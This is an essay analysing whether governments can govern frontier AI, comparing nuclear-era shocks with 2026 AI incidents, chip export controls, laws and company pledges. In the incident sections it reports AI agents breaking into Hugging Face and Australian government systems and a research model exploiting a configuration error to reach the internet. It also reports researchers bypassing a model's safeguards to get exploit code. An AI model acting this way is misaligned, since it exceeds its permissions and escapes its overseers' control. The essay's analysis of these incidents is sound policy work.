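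Two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a partial nuclear test ban. The crisis made American and Soviet leaders keener to reach an agreement, but it didn't solve their long dispute over inspections. The 1963 treaty avoided that dispute by covering only tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Both superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

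The shock of India's nuclear test persuaded supplier countries to use the control they already had over nuclear equipment. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. In 1975, seven supplier countries began meeting to coordinate their export rules.

After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government stayed silent until Swedish monitors picked up the fallout two days later. By September 1986, states had adopted one convention on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and another on helping countries after one, but neither required anyone to close a reactor. The IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects before Chernobyl.

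The ozone hole is a less clear case. States had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer two months before British scientists reported the hole, and the expedition that firmly linked it to CFCs announced its first results just after states signed the Montreal Protocol. The hole probably added urgency to talks that might have succeeded without it.

Hiroshima was a greater shock than any of these, but the plan for international control still failed for the reasons given earlier. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, rejects the story that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they couldn't prevent it.

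Anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role only in 1992. Because there was no agreement on the cause, the leak did not lead countries to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty.

COVID-19 killed millions, but governments and scientists never agreed whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, so the case for stricter rules on risky research remained in dispute. The American government did tighten its conditions for funding such research in 2024, and in 2025 it ordered a halt to funding for some experiments. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic doesn't fit the usual definition of a focusing event, since it was slow, worldwide and no surprise to experts.

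### What separates the two groups

The size of the harm doesn't explain the results. Two of the three shocks in the second group were by far the deadliest, while India's test killed nobody. Preparation fits better, because in all five successes somebody had done part of the work in advance. But the planners of 1946 also had a detailed proposal, and it differed from the successful rules in how much countries would have had to give up. The Soviet Union would have lost its best chance of matching American power, whereas the successful rules let countries keep their reactors, underground tests and refrigerators.

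Agreement on the cause and an affordable rule therefore seem to matter more than the number of deaths. This conclusion is fragile, because anyone who already knows how eight cases turned out can find some feature that separates the successes from the failures. Suppose an analyst tries 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each with a 50% chance of being present in any given case. The chance that at least one of them matches the outcome in seven or more of the eight cases is about 51%.

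The choice of cases and the definition of success matter here, as they do in the wider record of restraint. In *After Disaster*, Birkland guards against a biased choice of cases by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including those that changed little. Nobody can do the same for AI yet, because its record of serious incidents is so short.

### The AI incidents of 2026

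Most of the year's best-known incidents involved AI agents, models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called this the most severe activity of its kind that it had found in its models, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. OpenAI said its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones its staff did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems during security tests.

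The Australian case did less damage but had a larger effect on policy. In June an OpenAI agent collecting public health data entered three government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It reached private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI says the agent did not reach patients' records. The company noticed only in August, and on 10 September it emailed a general address at a government agency, as Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports, citing the BBC. The message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre.

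None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. Officials and the public are also supposed to learn of a focusing event almost at once, but Australians heard about the June breach in late September, and they reacted more to the disclosure than to the breach.

### How companies responded

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company had cut the models off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched those affecting its production safeguards,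 but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and in November said it was still holding the model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that developers must now produce stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended at each stage of training, which slows releases.

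Anthropic went further in one respect by delaying training of a model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that work on its next frontier model would begin in January instead of November and that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety and security projects. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay, which weakens the case for counting it as another result of the summer's incidents.

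These decisions are evidence that companies will give up some benefit, but how much is harder to judge. OpenAI's training pause ended within weeks. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much. The companies also chose the length of their pauses and can end them, so there is not yet a rule that would remain in force after attention fades.

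Customers also reacted, with several American banks restricting what their own agents could access and how long they could run. One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had made banks more hesitant to use the latest models (*US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, 2026). If buyers become wary of new models, a developer loses less by slowing down.

### How governments responded

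Australia moved fastest. On 10 November, less than seven weeks after the breach became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include a new regulator that could test models and impose penalties, and options for making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that police had opened no investigation.

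The response resembles the one to Chernobyl. In both cases governments were angry about the late warning, and a duty to report was an obvious remedy that put little burden on the responsible party. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry called for further measures, including stationing independent experts inside the leading companies.

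But Australia's response is unfinished. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), and the government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. The government also published the recommendations without the findings, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the proposed remedies address the cause.

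US Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach. He thought it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Sam Altman had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day after the hearing, Hawley, a Republican, and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that use them civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something.

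Hawley's position sets him against much of his party and the White House, so the American case is weakest in relying on a coalition. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press article carried by WPXI, reports that by early December members of Congress had produced several bills but no consensus. It cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats will control Congress from January, which may change the politics, though President Trump still opposes most restrictions.

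The European Union already had an AI law, and its AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. But in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Stegmüller describes doubt about whether the law covers tests on unreleased models. Lawmakers had prepared for harm from products on the market, and these agents were still in the laboratory.

### One great shock or many small ones?

Some people doubt that incidents like these will be enough to make AI governable. Röhrlich notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the horror of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable has demonstrated an existential threat from AI. A breach of a statistics portal, which Albanese called minor, gives voters little reason to imagine a catastrophe.

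Others expect smaller incidents to accumulate. The research that DeLeo and colleagues review partly supports them, finding that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for change, while repeated experience of the same problem often does. When warning signs accumulate within months, as they did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they can affect governments much as a sudden disaster would. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* similarly observes that nuclear cooperation came only after a series of incidents and near misses.

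The nuclear record favours the second view. Hiroshima, the deadliest use of the technology, led to no agreement on control, while a crisis that killed few people and a test that killed no one each led to one. The lack of a comparable AI disaster is therefore a weaker reason for pessimism than it first appears.

Repeated incidents make a lasting rule much more likely, though, only if they don't all meet the same obstacle. If each incident independently had a 10% chance of producing a lasting rule, ten incidents would have a 65% chance of producing at least one. But if the same obstacle blocks all ten, such as a president who opposes regulation, the tenth adds little to the first. The incidents also have to concern the same problem. In October the AI critic Gary Marcus listed reports of agents getting into bank accounts, attacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and a wave of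 hacking in Japan alongside the OpenAI cases (Marcus 2026, *Breaking news*). He says only that agents may have helped in the French attacks. Criminals using AI and agents escaping a company's control require different rules, which is easy to miss when they appear in one long list.

A shock in one country does not necessarily frighten another. According to the Homeland Security News Wire article, China recently saw American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in an advantage, much as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan.

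### The wrong lesson

In November 2026 a series of failures halted American air travel for hours, disrupted banks and took down Microsoft's email. Many people suspected an AI attack, but the homeland security secretary said he was 98% certain it was not one and blamed new technology running on very old computers. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and officials from the National Security Agency explained to Congress that AI tools had been finding so many security flaws that organisations were rushing out repairs faster than their systems could handle them.

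If Congress had legislated in the first few days, it might have punished developers for rogue agents that had nothing to do with the failures. It might also have told organisations to repair flaws faster, which could have caused more failures. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) recommends that Congress examine the systemic failures first, with the aim of regulating. But investigations take time, during which attention fades.

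Even a well-founded law can do harm that nobody notices in the rush to respond to a disaster. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the drug law passed after thalidomide had cut the number of new medicines by more than half without making them noticeably better. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Any such harm is easy to miss because patients who go without a drug that nobody developed don't appear in the news, and neither would people who go without a useful AI system that nobody built.

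### Drafting before the event

Governments can reduce both risks by preparing rules before they need them. Officials who have already argued over definitions, penalties and exceptions can act within weeks without drafting everything in a panic. It makes sense to pass a reporting law first, because it also helps investigators establish the cause of any later incident.

A harmless test can sometimes create pressure to regulate. In late 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported that its staff had got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, said that without a law a major attack using AI was a matter of "when – not if", according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the tests had used an older version of ChatGPT and that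 it had since made considerable improvements.

Several proposals already exist. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a regulator that could block training runs as well as releases. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, and a group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Kefauver's bill shaped the response to a disaster it was not written for, so the choice among these proposals could matter as much as the event that brings one to a vote. Large companies can afford to keep a draft ready at all times, which is a reason for legislators and independent researchers to write their own.

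Technical preparation takes the longest. A parliament can pass a reporting law within months of a disaster, but a limit on training runs in rival countries would need the monitoring devices that Baker and others consider essential, and those require years of research. If a disaster persuaded the United States and China to accept such a limit before the devices existed, they would probably have to settle for an agreement they could already verify, as the superpowers did with the 1963 test ban.

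## Which verdict do laws, agreements and controls since 2023 support?

No older technology closely resembles AI, so the many rules that people have made for AI itself since 2023 should be better evidence. Optimists cite the laws that passed, and pessimists cite the ones that governments delayed or dropped. But an event supports one verdict over the other only if it would be more likely were that verdict true.

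Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts this as

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an event if the optimists are right divided by its probability if the pessimists are right. Suppose a treaty had a 60% chance under the optimistic verdict and a 20% chance under the pessimistic one. The ratio is 3, so someone who started with 50% confidence in the optimistic verdict should multiply her odds by 3 and move to 75%. If the treaty had a 90% chance under both verdicts, the ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 50%, however prominent the treaty was.

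The verdicts also have to be definite. Here the optimistic verdict is that, over the next ten years, governments can hold all frontier developers to binding limits on what they train and release, and the pessimistic verdict is that they can't. Few people wrote down predictions beforehand, so an analyst mostly has to infer the probabilities from their arguments. That makes hindsight a problem, because both sides can easily persuade themselves they expected whatever happened.

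### Summits, and talks between Washington and Beijing

Three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025 produced no binding commitments. At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the next May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration.

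The declarations were to be expected under either verdict, since the signatories gave up nothing by signing them. The later loss of momentum was somewhat more likely under the pessimistic verdict. But the lack of a treaty after three years is only weak evidence for that verdict, since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after Hiroshima.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that a treaty made before advanced AI arrives was never likely. He thinks the United States wants little from other countries on AI because it can regulate its own developers. Serious checks would require access to model weights or details of training, which both great powers guard. Smaller countries have neither the leverage nor the expertise to push them into an agreement.

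Leicht also thinks governments disagree too much about how important AI is. When the Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers of chip buyers, India and the European Union had good reason to fight for better treatment, but he saw little sign that they did. Governments will also change their minds during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and almost failed once national leaders realised how much was at stake.

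Leicht instead expects heads of government to make narrow deals in a hurry after something goes wrong. His precedents are the naval treaty of 1922, signed when Britain could no longer afford the arms race, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

He wrote before the United States and China began their current talks on AI, so those talks are a reasonable test of his view. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The next exchange was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott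 Bessent said Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI take major military action by itself. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work.

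The pledge partly repeats one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 version covers more, but nobody has defined a "major" action, no inspector could check the software, and most commanders want to stay in charge anyway. Such a promise was likely whichever verdict is right. At the same Asia-Pacific summit, Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

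Leicht could count the agreement as a success for his forecast, since it is narrow and personal to the two leaders, and it followed a summer of incidents. The best counterargument is that his distinction between preventing and reacting matters less than he thinks. The incidents of 2026 hurt almost nobody, so an agreement that reacts to them still comes before any catastrophe. It also includes the two countries that matter most, without waiting for the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and capped their missiles in 1972. Leicht himself accepts that temporary treaties have often prepared the way for broader institutions.

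That reading depends on the dialogue growing, and nine years is a very long time in AI. A good early sign would be one government using the channel to warn the other about an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies. Such a warning would be unlikely if the pessimistic verdict were right, so it would be much stronger evidence than another summit.

### Chips that China could and couldn't buy

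Export controls on chips are the best test of the condition optimists favour most, a physical chokepoint. In October 2022 the American government began requiring a licence to sell China chips that both compute and exchange data with other chips above set speeds. It also restricted the machines that make such chips. The rules cover many chips made abroad, because factories everywhere use American technology.

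Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as its best chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later the government restricted the H800 too, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. After that, the government alternately tightened and loosened its controls.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule limits chip sales by country | Tighter |
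| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | It says it will license the H20 after all | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200, for a 25% share of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2026 | New limits on chips in third countries and on renting them remotely | Tighter |

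The latest rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. It also has a chokepoint in critical minerals. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

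Smugglers have weakened the controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that they got between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range because so little is known about the smuggling. Its middle estimate of 140,000 is almost as many as the 145,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run, although smugglers spread the chips among many buyers.

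Enforcement has been uneven. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had not added a company to its blacklist since October 2025. This was the longest gap since 2008, even though the bureau was asking for 147% more money for enforcement. Officials also disagree about how strict to be. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, though Commerce issued it.

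The controls' effect on Chinese developers is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same companies without them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its survey of large AI clusters, and China had about 15%. Some of that gap comes from higher American spending. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of rules. This shows that badly set limits weaken the controls, but not that every limit would fail.

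The controls left Chinese companies short of chips, as optimists expected. Smuggling, redesigned products and a push for substitutes also followed, as pessimists expected. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Together, the technical results hardly favour either verdict.

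The policy reversals are stronger evidence. In 2025 the American government loosened a control that was hurting its target, in a deal that gave it a share of the sales. Someone who worries about forgone benefit would have predicted this. Trump used the pessimists' argument about substitutes, warning that if America didn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". An optimist can reply that the reversals reflect one president's approach to trade, and that the November rule moved the other way. How far to accept that reply is a matter of judgement, and it makes a large difference to the result.

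### Binding laws

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law so far. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models, having them withdrawn from the European market and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

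The law's strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit, were to begin in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. Businesses had complained about the cost, and the technical standards weren't ready.

Pessimists can cite the delay as an example of commercial pressure. But the EU kept to its timetable for the handful of frontier developers and delayed rules for many thousands of ordinary businesses. This is roughly what we would expect if advanced AI is easier to govern when few actors can build it.

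American states have asked for less. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and let the state sue them over serious harm. A year later he signed a milder law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for such reports. Illinois has instead restricted one use of AI, barring companies since August 2025 from offering it as a substitute for a licensed therapist.

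In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Congress has been less hostile to them. Earlier that year, a budget bill included a proposed ban on enforcing such laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

These laws are strong evidence that governments can make AI companies report what they are doing. They are much weaker evidence that governments can impose binding limits on training and release, because the state laws contain hardly any such limits and nobody knows yet whether the EU would order a leading American model off the market. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear framework for AI, recommend safety standards of the sort these laws set, so a pessimist about restriction had no reason to expect such standards to fail.

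The thresholds have one weakness that pessimists did foresee, which is that they can miss models trained with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the compute set by the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of California's, which is 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU can still designate such a model by other criteria, but the model would not meet the automatic test.

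### Promises that companies made

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for them. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that promise. Anthropic now commits to publishing safety plans and risk reports, and it would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

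Pessimists predicted this, because a company loses more by stopping as its rivals catch up. But it is only mild evidence against the optimists, since most of them never relied on voluntary promises. A likelihood ratio of about 0.8 seems fair. The ratio would be much lower for anyone who had treated such policies as a substitute for law.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

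In principle, a joint promise solves the problem that undid Anthropic's promise, because a company that slows down together with its rivals doesn't fall behind them. But this accord requires no pause and includes no Chinese developer. Companies had good reason to sign it whether or not AI can be governed, so the signing is very little evidence either way. An auditor's report that delayed a profitable model would be strong evidence that AI can be governed.

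### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government in effect switched off a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

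On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

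The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic called it a narrow trick that exposed minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order withheld little from foreign attackers, who could use a Chinese model that American officials cannot recall.

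Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

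The legal basis was thin. The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer. Giving a foreigner source code inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But a chatbot user never sees the weights or the code, and regulators have long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce also based the letter on a regulation about military intelligence in a few named countries, but applied it worldwide.

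Commerce could reply that access amounts to an export because it allows distillation. But the regulations don't treat ordinary compiled software that way, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. A company sued on 23 June. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible for weights but much less so for remote use. He points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because it thought the law didn't already cover it.

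An optimist can say that the government brought the world's most advanced model under control within hours, without a treaty or inspectors. That is more than many people thought the law allowed. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, drew the opposite lesson, that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". Both have a point, because the government controlled Fable 5 through the company that held the weights and could not have done this to a model whose weights were already public. Many pessimists accept that closed models are easier to govern, so the episode surprised them less.

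### Who pays for the restriction?

To govern AI over ten years, states must be able to impose limits, and they must keep those limits when that means giving something up. Evidence that they can impose limits doesn't show that they will keep them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that governments are able to impose limits, and a 30% chance that they will keep them if they can. She should then put the chance of both at 21%. If the Fable 5 episode raised her 70% to 95%, the chance of both would rise only to about 29%.

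The suspension is little evidence of whether the government would sustain controls, because officials acted where they had the least to lose and stopped as the drawbacks grew. The suspension lasted 18 days, and most of the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers. The administration was already in a legal fight with the company over an attempt to label it a risk to military supply chains, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Investors complained that the freeze was helping Chinese rivals, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

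The letter may have a more lasting effect on a voluntary scheme, set up by an executive order of 2 June, in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part. Such a threat can make a voluntary scheme work fairly well. But Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to, and he doubted that more regulation meant more security. A power that depends so much on a few officials may disappear when they leave office. Anthropic itself wants Congress to let the government block unsafe models through a fair and open process.

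Chip controls have lasted much longer. They have survived a change of president and cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, so the United States has shown it will give up real benefits. But these controls restrict a rival, and between 2023 and 2026 neither the United States nor China held back its own leading developers for years while the other carried on. The closest examples are the training pauses of 2026, which were voluntary and mostly ended within weeks.

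This gap gives the pessimistic verdict only limited support. Until the summer of 2026, few governments thought frontier AI dangerous enough to justify such a sacrifice, so they probably would not have made one even if they could. The most important question is whether governments could make that sacrifice if they thought the danger justified it, and the record doesn't really test this.

### Two readers and three events

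Suppose Maria and Tom both start at 50% and consider three of these events. They agree on all the facts.

| Event | Maria's ratio | Tom's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The government suspends Fable 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The government loosens chip controls in 2025 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All three multiplied | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Belief in the optimistic verdict | 62% | 29% |

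A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Maria's odds of 1.6 become 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or 62%, and Tom's odds of 0.4 become 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%.

Tom and Maria rate the broken promise the same, so it lowers both their figures but doesn't add to their disagreement. The gap comes entirely from the suspension and the chip controls, which each contribute a factor of two. Tom's figure would rise to 44% if he accepted Maria's rating for either one, and to 62%, the same as hers, if he accepted both.

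Maria thinks the suspension was twice as likely in a world where governments can control AI. Tom thinks any government might lash out at one company. The suspension was surprising, but that doesn't support Maria's estimate, because it could have been unlikely under both verdicts. If it had a 10% chance under one verdict and a 5% chance under the other, her ratio of 2 is right, but if it had a 5% chance under both, the ratio is 1. On chips, Tom believes commercial pressure would loosen controls under almost any president, while Maria blames this president's bargaining habits. Another administration's record would help settle that, but more facts about June 2026 probably wouldn't.

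Anyone who adds more events will meet the same problem as with the Cold War treaties, because many of the American decisions since January 2025 came from one president and a small group of advisers. Five events with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 each would lower an estimate from 50% to 25%. If all five resulted from one man's views on regulation, they should count roughly once, and the estimate should fall only to 44%.

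## Does believing that AI cannot be governed make it true?

Maria and Tom were only observers, so their estimates could not affect what governments did. But if the presidents, chief executives and negotiators who would have to make and keep the rules decide that nobody can govern AI, they may stop trying, and that may make their verdict true.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In one of his examples, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, so a run on a bank that was already insolvent would not count. The pessimistic verdict on AI is therefore self-fulfilling only if governments could have controlled AI had they expected to succeed.

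### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. Most scholars who study technology reject it, but Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds it throughout public discussion of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, describes AI as an outside force acting on workers, although he thinks laws could protect them. The article quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that when influential people believe in determinism, their belief has consequences whether or not determinism is correct.

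People who call AI inevitable may mean that somebody will build it, or that no rule can affect who builds it, when or how. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. By 1900 somebody was bound to sell cars, yet laws have greatly changed how safe cars are and who may drive them.

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described humanity's entry into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But he called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On The Adolescence of Technology*). By November he was writing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

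The first claim can still lead to the second. "Someone will build it anyway" gives each company a reason not to hold back, and if every company accepts it, none will. (Several of the abandoned technologies that Maas collected had also once seemed inevitable.)

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how a forecast could cause a race. Two developers each choose restraint or racing. The table gives one developer's payoff in invented units, and her rival faces the same choices.

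| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| She restrains | 4 | 0 |
| She races | 3 | 2 |

Racing while her rival holds back gives her a lead, but it is worth less to her than joint restraint because she takes risks that the two of them could have avoided. If she thinks the rival will restrain himself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to her and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. She should therefore restrain herself only if p is greater than two thirds.

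Suppose she puts p at 0.7. Restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so she holds back. Then a respected analyst persuades her that AI is ungovernable, and she lowers p to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so she races. Her rival sees this and races too, because he would now get 0 from restraint and 2 from racing. They each get 2 instead of 4, and the analyst appears to have been right, even though the chips, the inspections and the money are the same as before.

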